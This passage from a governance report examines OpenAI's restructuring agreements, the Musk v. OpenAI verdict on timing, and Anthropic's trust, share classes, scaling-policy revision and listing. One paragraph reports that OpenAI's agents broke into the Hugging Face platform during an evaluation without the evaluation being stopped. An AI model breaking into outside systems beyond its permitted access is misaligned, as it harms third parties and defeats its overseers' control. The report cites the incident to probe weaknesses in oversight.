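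But the purpose they protected differed slightly from the original. In the certificate of incorporation that the Harvard chapter quotes, OpenAI promised to fund AI research and "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". In the version Chan Loui quotes, the purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and OpenAI will "seek to distribute" the technology instead. The Delaware announcement presents the AGI mission as the one OpenAI had when it incorporated in 2015. California also used the current certificate as its baseline. Neither official revived the open-source promise, which OpenAI had dropped from its legal purpose before the review began.

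### What OpenAI agreed to

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, announced on 28 October 2025 that she would not object to OpenAI's restructuring. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had reached a written agreement with the company a day earlier. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains fuller terms than Delaware's, but the main ones overlap.

| Subject | What OpenAI agreed | What this leaves open |
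|---|---|---|
| Control | The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them | The nonprofit's board can choose to give up the special shares that carry this power |
| Safety decisions | The company's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests | The agreement does not define "safety and security issues" |
| Releases | The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds | The committee has to know enough about the model to object |
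| Separate directors | Within a year, the committee's chair and at least one other director will sit only on the nonprofit's board | Everyone else can sit on both boards |
| Mission | The company has the same mission as the nonprofit, which must approve any change to it in writing | Largely the same people may propose and approve the change |
| Reporting | The company publishes a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year | OpenAI chooses most of what goes into it |

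The rule on safety decisions is the most valuable, because it suspends the usual requirement that directors of a public benefit corporation balance competing interests. If a delay would cost the company $1 billion and slightly reduce the chance of a serious accident, the directors are not supposed to consider the $1 billion. In practice, they could still argue that OpenAI needs the money for its mission, as the company has argued since 2018.

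The overlap between the boards is the main weakness. The Harvard chapter cites research on companies owned by foundations, which are more common in Europe. It suggests that some separation between the foundation's directors and the company's managers helps stop the profit motive from taking over the managers. California instead relies partly on annual training to teach directors who sit on both boards about their separate duties. The company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training.

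California also bargained for things that have little to do with AI safety. OpenAI promised to keep its headquarters in the state, subject to its directors' duties. The memorandum records that the company generates thousands of jobs and over $1 billion a year for the state's economy. Bonta could reasonably care about jobs in California, but an official who wants a company to stay has a reason not to push it too hard, even when he also represents the public's interest in a charity.

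### What happens if OpenAI breaks the agreement

OpenAI must give California Attorney General Rob Bonta at least 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change in who controls the company, a change to its mission, a reduction in the nonprofit's special rights, or a headquarters move out of California. Bonta's office can hire experts to examine the proposal and charge the nonprofit for the cost. It also meets senior company staff every quarter and members of a nonprofit board committee twice a year.

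The notice period gives the attorney general time to go to court but not a veto. The memorandum sets no fines. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, where a judge could presumably order OpenAI to keep its commitments. Bonta also made his consent conditional on the accuracy of what OpenAI had told him. If OpenAI's statements turned out to be false, he could reopen the matter, although a court might hesitate to undo a restructuring after investors had put in tens of billions of dollars. Soon after the deal, Not For Private Gain quoted Jennings as saying that her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom".

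Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. There is now a little evidence that it has. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, testified at the Musk trial that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models. He said its requests for more information had delayed others, and that nobody had resisted.

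Not For Private Gain (2026) reports this testimony in a review of roughly the first ten months under the agreements. The group had campaigned against the restructuring but credits OpenAI for the delays. It mostly criticises the committee's ability to find things out. The members are part-time, and the group found no public sign that the committee has its own staff. Nobody outside OpenAI knows which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. A week's delay to finish a test would be much weaker evidence of independence than a three-month delay to an important product.

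By September 2026 OpenAI had also not named the second director who would sit only on the nonprofit's board, though it had until late October to do so. The two directors it had added, David Vélez and Robin Vince, sat on both boards, and each ran a company that OpenAI featured on its website as a customer.

The group's strongest example is from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that there was no need to stop it. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee. If nobody did, its power to halt a release was of little use, because the damage happened during testing. The agreements cover model development as well as deployment, so the attorneys general could use one of their regular meetings to ask what the committee knew.

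### Why donors and the public can rarely sue

Usually only a charity's directors and the state attorney general can sue to enforce the directors' duties. This rule protects charities from constant litigation. If every donor could sue, a hospital with 50,000 donors might face dozens of incompatible claims about what they had meant it to do. If every beneficiary could sue, anyone could sue OpenAI, because its mission is to benefit all of humanity. But when directors misbehave and the attorney general is busy, understaffed or uninterested, nobody else can do much.

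Musk tried to get round this by claiming that the gifts he made in OpenAI's early years, about $38 million in total, had created a charitable trust, which requires the recipient to use property for a specified charitable purpose. He alleged that Altman and Greg Brockman had obtained the money by promising a nonprofit, then used it to build a business that made them and others rich. He sued for breach of the trust and for unjust enrichment, which means keeping a benefit one has no right to. He also accused Microsoft of helping them.

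According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Musk wanted the court to reverse the reorganisation, remove Altman and Brockman, and make OpenAI and Microsoft give up as much as $180 billion. Schrager reports that Musk's expert witness traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to his donations, about 3,500 times what he had given. An attorney general could have asked for a change in governance without calculating how much of OpenAI's value came from donations.

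The trial began in Oakland, California, on 27 April 2026. OpenAI's lawyers argued that nobody had promised Musk that OpenAI would always be a nonprofit, and that he had wanted a for-profit company himself. They presented evidence that he had told associates to register a corporation in OpenAI's name. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* reports that in early 2018 he proposed taking control of OpenAI through a majority stake or a merger with his car company, Tesla. His co-founders refused, and he left the board that year.

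OpenAI also said that Musk was attacking a competitor, since he had founded xAI in 2023. Gold (2026), in *Musk wanted to settle with OpenAI just days before their courtroom showdown*, reports that two days before the trial, Musk asked Brockman whether he was interested in a settlement. When Brockman suggested that both sides drop their claims, Musk replied that Brockman and Altman would soon be "the most hated men in America". The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, refused to admit the message because OpenAI should have introduced it while Musk was testifying.

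Musk was a bitter competitor, but he may still have had a valid claim about the mission. Few other donors could have paid for the case. But his motives made it easy to treat the trial as a feud between two rich men, which was convenient for OpenAI.

### A verdict about dates

On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. They were an advisory jury, so the decision was legally Gonzalez Rogers's to make, and she adopted their finding. According to DW, she said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it.

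A statute of limitations sets a deadline for bringing a claim. Musk filed in 2024 and could not recover for harm done before August 2021, November 2021 or August 2022, depending on the claim. The jurors accepted that he had known for years about OpenAI's plans to raise outside money and become more commercial.

Musk's best evidence on timing may have been a 2022 exchange with Altman in which Musk called OpenAI's $20 billion valuation a "bait and switch". Altman answered, "I agree it feels bad", and pointed out that Musk had turned down shares in the company. Musk could say that this was when he understood what had happened. But OpenAI had publicly announced its capped-profit company in March 2019, and Microsoft's first $1 billion followed a few months later.

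The jury did not decide whether a charitable trust existed, whether anyone had breached it or whether Microsoft had helped. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese legal commentary that cites the court documents, explains that the form told jurors to skip these questions if they found that Musk had sued too late. Some reports are misleading on this point, such as NDTV Profit's *Musk-Altman Judge Sends OpenAI Battle To Mediator*, which says that the jury rejected the claim that OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its founding principles.

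Lawmakers have good reasons to set deadlines for suing, since witnesses forget and investors need to know what they own. But deadlines are hard to apply to mission drift, because it consists of many small changes. A donor who had sued in March 2019 would have heard that the nonprofit was still in control and that investors' returns were capped. By 2024 the change was much clearer, but most of Musk's time to sue had run out. OpenAI still repeated its founding promise about financial return in the tax return it filed in November 2024. Musk complained that the judge had given a "free license to loot charities" to anyone who kept quiet for a few years. This is unfair, since OpenAI had announced the main changes openly, but a donor who gives managers the benefit of the doubt does risk losing the right to sue.

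The outcome does not bind the attorneys general, who were not parties to the case. It may make them the only realistic enforcers of OpenAI's mission, because few donors will want to sue after Musk's experience.

Musk promised to appeal but had not formally appealed by August 2026. A losing party normally has to wait until all the claims in a case are decided, and some were still undecided. On 19 May his lawyers asked for a separate final judgment on the charity claims, which would have let him appeal at once. The court had not granted it by 10 August, according to Mondaq. In July Gonzalez Rogers appointed a mediator to try to settle everything that remained, including Musk's claims that OpenAI and Microsoft restrict competition and OpenAI's counterclaims against him.

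xAI's appeal, which reached a federal appeals court the same summer, is a separate case. It concerns the alleged poaching of engineers to obtain trade secrets, according to MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026).

### Will investors win, or will guardians go too far?

Legal scholars disagree about which danger is greater. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of public companies to give up social commitments under market pressure.

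Suppose shares in a clean company trade at $100, and a bidder who plans to raise profits by polluting offers $110. Someone with 100 shares gains $1,000 by selling. She might give up $50,000 to prevent the pollution if the decision were hers alone. But if there is only one chance in 10,000 that her shares will decide the outcome, refusing the offer is worth $5 to her. She sells, and so do other shareholders who dislike pollution as much as she does. The directors can foresee this, so they may have the company start polluting to keep the share price up and avoid the takeover.

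Hart and Zingales suggest protecting such a company by moving power from shareholders to the board, for instance with a board like that of a charitable foundation. OpenAI had such a board in 2023, but it did not protect the company. The Harvard chapter argues that OpenAI had guarded against shareholders, when the pressure came from "superstakeholders", its name for employees and suppliers who own a large claim on future profits and can also cripple the company by leaving. OpenAI had no scattered shareholders who could sell it to a bidder.

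Owning shares can also make employees more willing to take risks. An engineer who earns only a salary loses her job if a risky strategy fails and gains little if it succeeds, so she has reason to be cautious. If she also owns shares that could make her a millionaire, the same risk may look attractive. The chapter considers paying staff more shares when the company meets safety goals, but safety is hard to measure and some harms would appear long after a typical three-year bonus period. Another idea is a bond that the company need not repay if it keeps to its social goals, but few investors would buy such bonds on the scale that AI requires.

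Alexandra Andhov and Ian Murray reach a similar conclusion from OpenAI's legal history in *OpenAI: Governance for Public Good or Private Gain?* According to the University of Auckland's *OpenAI's evolution examined amid Musk lawsuit*, they found that OpenAI adopted safeguards at every stage, but major funders and the need for capital then put those safeguards under pressure. They also warn that confusing OpenAI's legal purpose with its public mission statements conceals how far the organisation has moved. The missing promise about open source is a good example.

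The foundation appoints all of the company's directors and can stop a release through its committee, so Andhov goes too far when she says that the mission has moved to a foundation with "no direct control over the commercial operations". Her criticism of the foundation's independence is more persuasive, because these rights protect the mission only if the people who hold them are willing to use them against the company.

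Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School worry about directors who are too willing to sacrifice profit for a company's mission. They call these directors "self-appointed mission guardians", who decide how much profit to give up but do not answer to the investors whose money it is. Their main example, summarised in Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of ‘self-appointed mission guardians’* (2026), is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that would protect the brand's social mission and largely choose its own members. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling in territories controlled by Israel. Several American states' pension funds sold their Unilever investments, and Fried and Reiter think the dispute contributed to billions of dollars in lost market value. Unilever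 then transferred the rights to sell the ice cream in those territories, so the board did not achieve its aim.

They see the same pattern in Altman's dismissal, and they have a strong case on harm to the mission. The directors set out to strengthen oversight and lost their seats, several prominent safety researchers later left, and OpenAI began planning to remove the nonprofit from control. The case is weaker on harm to investors, who faced a frightening five days but owned part of an $80 billion company three months later. Although the directors did not answer to shareholders, they were not really unaccountable, because they could not govern without the staff and Microsoft. The Harvard chapter is closer to the truth about who held power in November 2023, although it describes its account of what happened as partly speculation.

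The attorneys general's agreement fits neither theory very well. Investors got ordinary shares without a cap on returns, as the theory of amoral drift predicts, but they did not get a company free of nonprofit control, even with $20 billion at stake. The Harvard chapter ends by advising citizens who take AI risks seriously not to rely on companies' private arrangements, and in this case public officials achieved more than the board had. The agreement also partly meets Fried and Reiter's objection, because the guardians must now explain themselves to California several times a year. It does little for an investor who thinks the guardians are too cautious, since Bonta and Jennings have no duty to protect OpenAI's profits.

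Musk's case partly supports Andhov and Murray's view that the safeguards are weak, but not any claim that OpenAI betrayed its purpose, which no court has decided. It also makes Fried and Reiter's complaint about accountability look one-sided, because directors who neglect the mission are even harder to challenge than directors who pursue it too zealously. In 2023 the staff and Microsoft could discipline an overzealous board within a week, while a donor who thought the board had done too little spent two years in court without getting a ruling on that question.

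## Anthropic's safety commitments, its trust and its stock market listing

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in 2021. They wanted a company that could raise money without losing its mission. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, had been OpenAI's vice president for research and wrote most of its Charter, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. His sister Daniela is Anthropic's president. Since at least 2023, Anthropic's charter has given its purpose as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit ...". But in February 2026 the company gave up its best-known safety promise, and before its shares began trading that November its founders acquired a majority of the ordinary shareholder votes.

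When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, Anthropic's investors and customers asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen there. He told them it could not. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had talked to Anthropic while it was designing its structure, said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that she could imagine it happening.

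### A trust that chooses directors

In September 2023, Anthropic explained its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) by arguing that a dangerous AI model could harm the general public, who cannot protect themselves by refusing a bad deal as customers, workers and suppliers can. Public benefit corporation (PBC) status gives directors little incentive to consider the public, because only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them. Anthropic therefore gave the trust, which has no financial interest in the company, the power to elect some of the company's directors, and promised that these would be a majority within four years.

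Anthropic's trustees can only choose and remove directors, whereas OpenAI's nonprofit board could dismiss Altman itself in 2023. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* finds no direct power over the chief executive in the prospectus. To remove Amodei, the trustees would have to persuade the directors they had elected, or replace them with others who agreed. This would take longer than a board vote, giving the trustees more time to explain themselves and staff and investors more time to resist.

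Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees, and the trustees elect their successors for one-year terms. The first five included Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, but both soon left. Parallax's 2026 blog post *the trust* lists three trustees, with backgrounds in global health, national security and law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, says the trust still looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. In a technical dispute, trustees who know how to supervise a large organisation may find it hard to judge whether a safety test was good enough, and may defer to the managers who ran it.

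The trust gained its majority in April 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. It lost that majority in May, when another of its directors, Jay Kreps, resigned, and his seat was still empty in early October. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) counts three directors elected by the trust at that point and three elected by stockholders, with the chief executive breaking most ties. For about five months, Amodei could therefore have cast the deciding vote on a board that the trust was supposed to control, though the trust could have prevented this by filling the seat.

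### Five classes of shares

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, describes five classes of common stock. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that only one is for sale to the public.

| Class | Who holds it | What the holder can decide | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
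| A | Public investors, founders and other shareholders | One vote per share on general matters, together 49.9% | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, a company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of directors the trust does not choose | No |
| T | The LTBT | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
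| N | Mainly business partners | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |

The founders' share was a late addition. Before the public filing, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra voting power, and that the aim of giving it to them was to insulate them from outside shareholders. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compares the drafts of the prospectus and finds no such share in the first, which relied on the trust alone. Anthropic justifies the share by calling the seven founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". According to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*, one early employee, Benjamin Mann, is not a member of Founder LLC, although Anthropic acknowledges in the prospectus that people often call him a co-founder.

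### Two votes

Suppose a pension fund proposes that Anthropic publish how much it spends on safety research. Every outside investor votes for the proposal and all seven founders oppose it. The founders also own Class A shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that these give each of them 1.6 per cent of the total vote after the offering, or 11.2 per cent together. For every 1,000 votes:

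| Voter | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Founder LLC (Class F) | 0 | 501 |
| Founders' own Class A shares | 0 | 112 |
| All other Class A shares | 387 | 0 |
| Total | 387 | 613 |

Each founder has one vote within Founder LLC, and a majority normally directs the whole Class F vote. If three founders supported the pension fund, their own Class A shares would raise its total to 435, but the other four would still cast all 501 Class F votes against it.

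If the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F votes generally divide in the same proportion as the Class A votes. For example, if one founder has left and the other six split evenly, a proposal backed by 60 per cent of Class A votes also receives 60 per cent of Class F votes and passes. Public shareholders can therefore decide an ordinary question only when the founders are deadlocked.

The election of the trust's directors works differently. Anthropic's board had seven seats in October 2026. If the trustees wanted to replace one of the trust's directors who had approved a risky release, the trust would cast the only vote, because it holds the only Class T share. The 1,000 votes in the first example would not count, even if all of them would have gone to the existing director.

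The trust fills four of the seven seats in this way, and Founder LLC's 501 votes normally decide the other three. Public investors choose none of the directors, however many shares they buy. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) rightly warns against adding the trust's power and Founder LLC's together as if they were percentages of the same vote.

These rules also protect the wording of the mission. Under Delaware law, the board must normally approve a change to a company's charter before stockholders vote on it. The trust's directors could therefore block a change to Anthropic's purpose in the board vote, and the founders could block it in the stockholder vote. Outside investors could not make the change on their own, even if they all wanted it.

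The makeup of the board's committees gives managers more influence than the table suggests. Nasdaq rules do not require a "controlled company" to have an independent nominating committee, and Anthropic qualifies for this exemption because of the trust's power over the board. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL, says that Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominations and governance committee. The trust is meant to be independent of management, but its power over the board has made it easier for a manager to help choose directors.

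### How the trust can be overruled

Anthropic did not design the trust to be permanent. It called the trust an experiment in 2023 and expected to make most changes with the trustees' agreement. But it also included "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without that agreement. The required majority was to rise as the trust gained more seats, but Anthropic's announcement did not give the figures.

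The forum essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything its stockholders disliked. This was a reasonable worry, since Amazon and Google were among the largest investors. According to Fortune (2026), Fried and Reiter think investors' power over the trust makes Anthropic's model better than OpenAI's. They distrust unaccountable mission guardians, and a supermajority of Anthropic's investors can end the arrangement.

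In a post, loops found nothing in the charter in force in early October 2026 that allowed anyone to override the trust. Under that charter, the trust's special stock could become ordinary shares only if the trust consented and several classes of shareholders supported the change. The override power Anthropic had described in 2023 therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. The cover of the prospectus says only that Class E, the employees' class, carries votes on "certain limited matters", which Popular AI describes as "specified protections". On this evidence, Class E gives staff no say in ordinary business, but the founders need their support to overrule the trustees. The accounts that attribute this power to investors in general were all written before the founders'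 share became public.

Outside investors have probably become less of a threat to the trust as a result. If an override still depended on general stockholder votes, these investors could supply at most 49.9 per cent without Founder LLC, which is less than a simple majority. The founders and employees have become more of a threat. OpenAI's chief executive defeated its board in November 2023 with the support of staff who owned shares, and Anthropic's trustees would be weakest in the same kind of dispute.

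Anthropic has also planned for a future without the trust's special share, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". According to KSL, even if the share went to someone with no duty to the mission, directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. The legal purpose would remain, but its effect would depend mostly on who the directors are.

### What happens as founders leave

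The Class F share keeps its full power as founders leave. While all seven remain, four can direct its 50.1 per cent. If only three remained, two could normally do so, although some decisions require a larger majority. Control would therefore pass to fewer people before it ended.

Founder LLC loses the Class F share if it has fewer than three eligible founders for 90 consecutive days. Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which describes the final prospectus, says that a 450-day transition then begins, after which the company takes back the share without paying for it, about a year and a half after the process started. The share has no fixed expiry date, so three founders who stayed for thirty years could keep it throughout.

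Once the Class F share is gone, Class A shareholders will decide ordinary matters and elect the directors whom the trust does not choose. The board will also divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so an investor who wanted to replace several directors would have to win votes at more than one annual meeting. The trust would probably have more power over the board than any other shareholder, but the prospectus denies it any authority over strategy or daily management. Mowshowitz's claim that the trust will run Anthropic at this stage is therefore too strong.

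### The pledge to pause

The structure had its first serious test before it was complete. In September 2023 Anthropic had published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which sorted AI models into safety levels modelled on the biosafety levels laboratories use for dangerous germs. A model that could substantially help someone cause a catastrophe belonged at level 3 and needed much stronger protection against theft and misuse. If its models' capabilities grew faster than it could put such protection in place, Anthropic would pause training more powerful models. The company argued that this gave it a commercial reason to solve safety problems, because it would otherwise have to stop training them.

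Even the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy allowed the company to loosen the rules in an emergency, for instance if a rogue state were about to cause a global catastrophe with AI. A 2024 revision added a broader exception, under which Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, since Anthropic's contribution to the total risk would then be small. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, made competitors' behaviour part of the normal rule.

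| Subject | First version, 2023 | Version 3.0, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Pause training of more powerful models | No general promise to pause |
| Competitors | Relevant only in an extreme emergency | A pause depends on Anthropic having a significant lead |
| Higher levels of safety | Conditions that Anthropic must meet itself | Partly recommendations for the whole industry |
| Public account | Publish safety levels and test results | Publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals, and regular Risk Reports |

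Suppose Anthropic finds that an unfinished model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, its security is not good enough to prevent the model from being stolen, and a rival is two months behind. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic should stop until its security is ready. Because its lead is small, version 3.0 does not commit it to stopping, but it should explain the risk and its plans publicly.

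Anthropic gave several reasons. It had hoped in 2023 that governments and competitors would adopt similar rules, but most had not. Its scientists had found it hard to tell whether a model had passed a threshold, because tests could neither show that a model was dangerous nor rule it out. Some of the security needed for the most capable models might be beyond any company acting alone. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, told TIME that Anthropic would help nobody by stopping training while its competitors carried on. Parallax adds that a hard limit had given the company an incentive to misreport how close it was to that limit.

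Critics reply that Anthropic abandoned the promise in the very situation it was made for. Competition was intense in 2023 too, and a promise to pause only when Anthropic would lose little by pausing is not reassuring. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it has a significant lead. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, thought the change understandable but feared that without clear thresholds, danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm.

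The critics are right that the old promise was valuable to outsiders, because employees, customers and legislators could check whether Anthropic had paused but can rarely check whether it has weighed a risk properly. Kaplan's argument is still serious, since a pause by one company may only change who builds the dangerous model. But Anthropic could have made the same argument in 2023, when it chose to make the promise anyway, and it had since learned mainly that others would not follow.

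By the test that separates drift from legitimate adaptation, this was an adaptation, because Anthropic announced the new policy, gave reasons and published the old text alongside it. However, the trust was poorly placed to object. The policy required the board to consult the trust about changes, but the trust did not gain its majority on the board until seven weeks later, and no trustee objected publicly. Anthropic was not yielding to pressure on every subject, since it was refusing demands from the Pentagon that same week.

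### Did Anthropic promise not to push the frontier?

A related dispute is about whether Anthropic ever promised to limit the capability of the models it released. Some early supporters believed that it would build models about as capable as the best available, in order to study them, but would not release anything clearly better, because that might provoke competitors to move faster.

The best public evidence for this belief is *Core Views on AI Safety*, an essay that Anthropic published in March 2023. The company said it did not wish to speed up progress in AI capabilities and generally did not publish research that would do so. It had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but used it for safety research, and released a version only after the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Private evidence appears in forum posts from March 2024, which report that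 Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, had understood from Amodei that Anthropic would not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch.

The posts were a reaction to Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic had just released with better test results than OpenAI had published for GPT-4. Anthropic's defenders answered that the lead was small, that OpenAI probably had better models it had not released, and that no published document contained such a promise. *Core Views on AI Safety* also argued that serious safety research needs frontier models, and Anthropic repeated this when it announced the trust. A fundraising document that TechCrunch reported in April 2023 described plans for a model ten times more capable than any then available, and said that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 might be impossible to catch.

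Anthropic therefore did not break a published commitment. It had described a cautious practice and an intention, but not precisely enough to be held to either. Still, people who heard about the caution could reasonably have taken it for a commitment, and those who relied on Amodei's reported private assurance had no text to enforce. Investors who read the fundraising document knew more about the company's plans than people who read only the essay. Unlike the changes to the RSP, this change of direction came without an open decision that supporters could have contested.

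By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus that its core business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Anthropic still shows some of its earlier restraint in how it releases models. In November 2026 it introduced two versions of its newest model and offered one, Claude Mythos 5.2, only to vetted organisations, for work such as cybersecurity and biomedical research.

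### Investors who also sell computing power

Anthropic set up its early structure before it raised most of its money. It raised about $7 billion in the year to May 2024, mainly from Amazon and Google, according to TIME. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) reports that it raised $65 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion. Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* (2026) calculates that investors paid the equivalent of $5.61 a share in March 2025 and $58.90 in the May 2026 round, a more than tenfold rise.

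Much of this money pays for computing. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) lists Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Broadcom and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI among the suppliers, so for several companies Anthropic is at once a customer, an investment and a competitor. Business partners hold mainly Class N shares and normally cannot vote, but a supplier that can delay chip deliveries has the kind of informal influence Selznick described.

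The size of the contracts may matter more than who the suppliers are. By 10 November 2026 Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure and much of it running to 2045, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) notes that a slightly earlier total of $895.4 billion excluded a possible $150–175 billion under contracts without fixed amounts.

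Of the $900.9 billion, $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, or $67.8 billion a year at that rate. Without further growth, its revenue would not cover the coming year's computing bill, let alone its staff. Customers buy the newest models, so a long pause would threaten the growth Anthropic needs to pay for its computing contracts.

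Anthropic looks able to afford a pause of a few months. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion, and it expected the listing and a private share sale to raise another $84.6 billion after fees. Together these would cover the $70.7 billion about three times. A pause of several years, however, would probably force the company to renegotiate or break contracts. In 2023, Anthropic could promise to pause with very little to pay for while it waited.

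Anthropic's published losses are a poor guide to this pressure. Its net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026 came mostly from an accounting charge of about $94.3 billion, recorded because Anthropic's own value had risen. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the third-quarter operating loss included $2.0 billion for matching employees' gifts to charity. Without the matching charge, the company would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Shareholders therefore paid for a social purpose, though that purpose was charity rather than safety.

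### The listing and its warnings

Anthropic filed confidentially for a listing on 1 June 2026 and publicly on 26 October, and its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. On 10 November it set a price range of $70 to $78 a share, which valued it at up to $1.02 trillion. The company and existing shareholders planned to sell as much as $64.4 billion of shares to the public, and business partners including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom were to buy another $26 billion privately.

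Each founder planned to sell shares worth about $250 million at the middle of the price range and keep more than $17 billion worth. They have pledged 80 per cent of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The pledge weakens their personal incentive to put profit first but does not remove it, because the remaining fifth is still a fortune and a higher share price would also mean more for their charities. The trustees have no such stake, so some of the people with power to overrule them have far more money at risk than they do.

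The prospectus warns investors that the company may put its mission ahead of their returns. The company might delay or abandon profitable opportunities, and its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with "short, medium or long-term financial interests" and reduce the value of Class A shares. The prospectus also warns that the trust, Founder LLC and individual founders may have interests different from those of investors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, which cites CNBC. Given these warnings, an investor who lost money because Anthropic delayed a model could not easily claim to have been misled.

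Such warnings protect a company from lawsuits but do not commit it to any sacrifice. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic tries to sound like a normal company by playing down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He notes that it is ready to let in outside evaluators but treats the slower pace Amodei called for in September as something the whole industry would have to adopt. This position is consistent with version 3.0 of the RSP and gives investors little reason to expect Anthropic to pause alone.

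In an amendment of 2 November, Anthropic warned more specifically that it "may imminently meet" the RSP's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", which would trigger additional safety requirements. The business plan aims for something close to this, under the name of closing the loop. The managers will therefore decide how much caution the threshold requires just as the company achieves what it has told shareholders it needs to survive.

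The listing allows more shareholders to sue over how Anthropic's directors balance profit and public benefit. Delaware law limits such suits against a public benefit corporation to shareholders who hold at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Two per cent of Anthropic would have cost about $20 billion, so before the listing only very large investors, or many smaller ones acting together, could have sued. Now a shareholder with $2 million in shares could accuse the directors of either neglecting safety or giving it too much weight. Either case would be hard to win because courts defer to informed and disinterested directors.

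## Purposes without an independent guardian: DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all claimed a public purpose for their AI work, but no independent body has had the power to enforce it. DeepMind's founders spent years trying to create one. Meta's commitment to open models depended on its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who controls most of the shareholder votes. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accepted a legal duty to society and gave it up 13 months later without announcing it. If mission guardians slow change, these three companies should have changed faster than OpenAI or Anthropic.

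### DeepMind's attempt to become independent

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else. Google bought the company in 2014, for $400 million according to the technology journalist Tim Smith, though other accounts give a higher price. Press reports at the time said that the founders had made an ethics board a condition of the sale. Neither company named the board's members or published its terms, so outsiders could not tell whether Google had kept to the condition. Later accounts describe only one meeting, in 2015 at Musk's rocket company, SpaceX.

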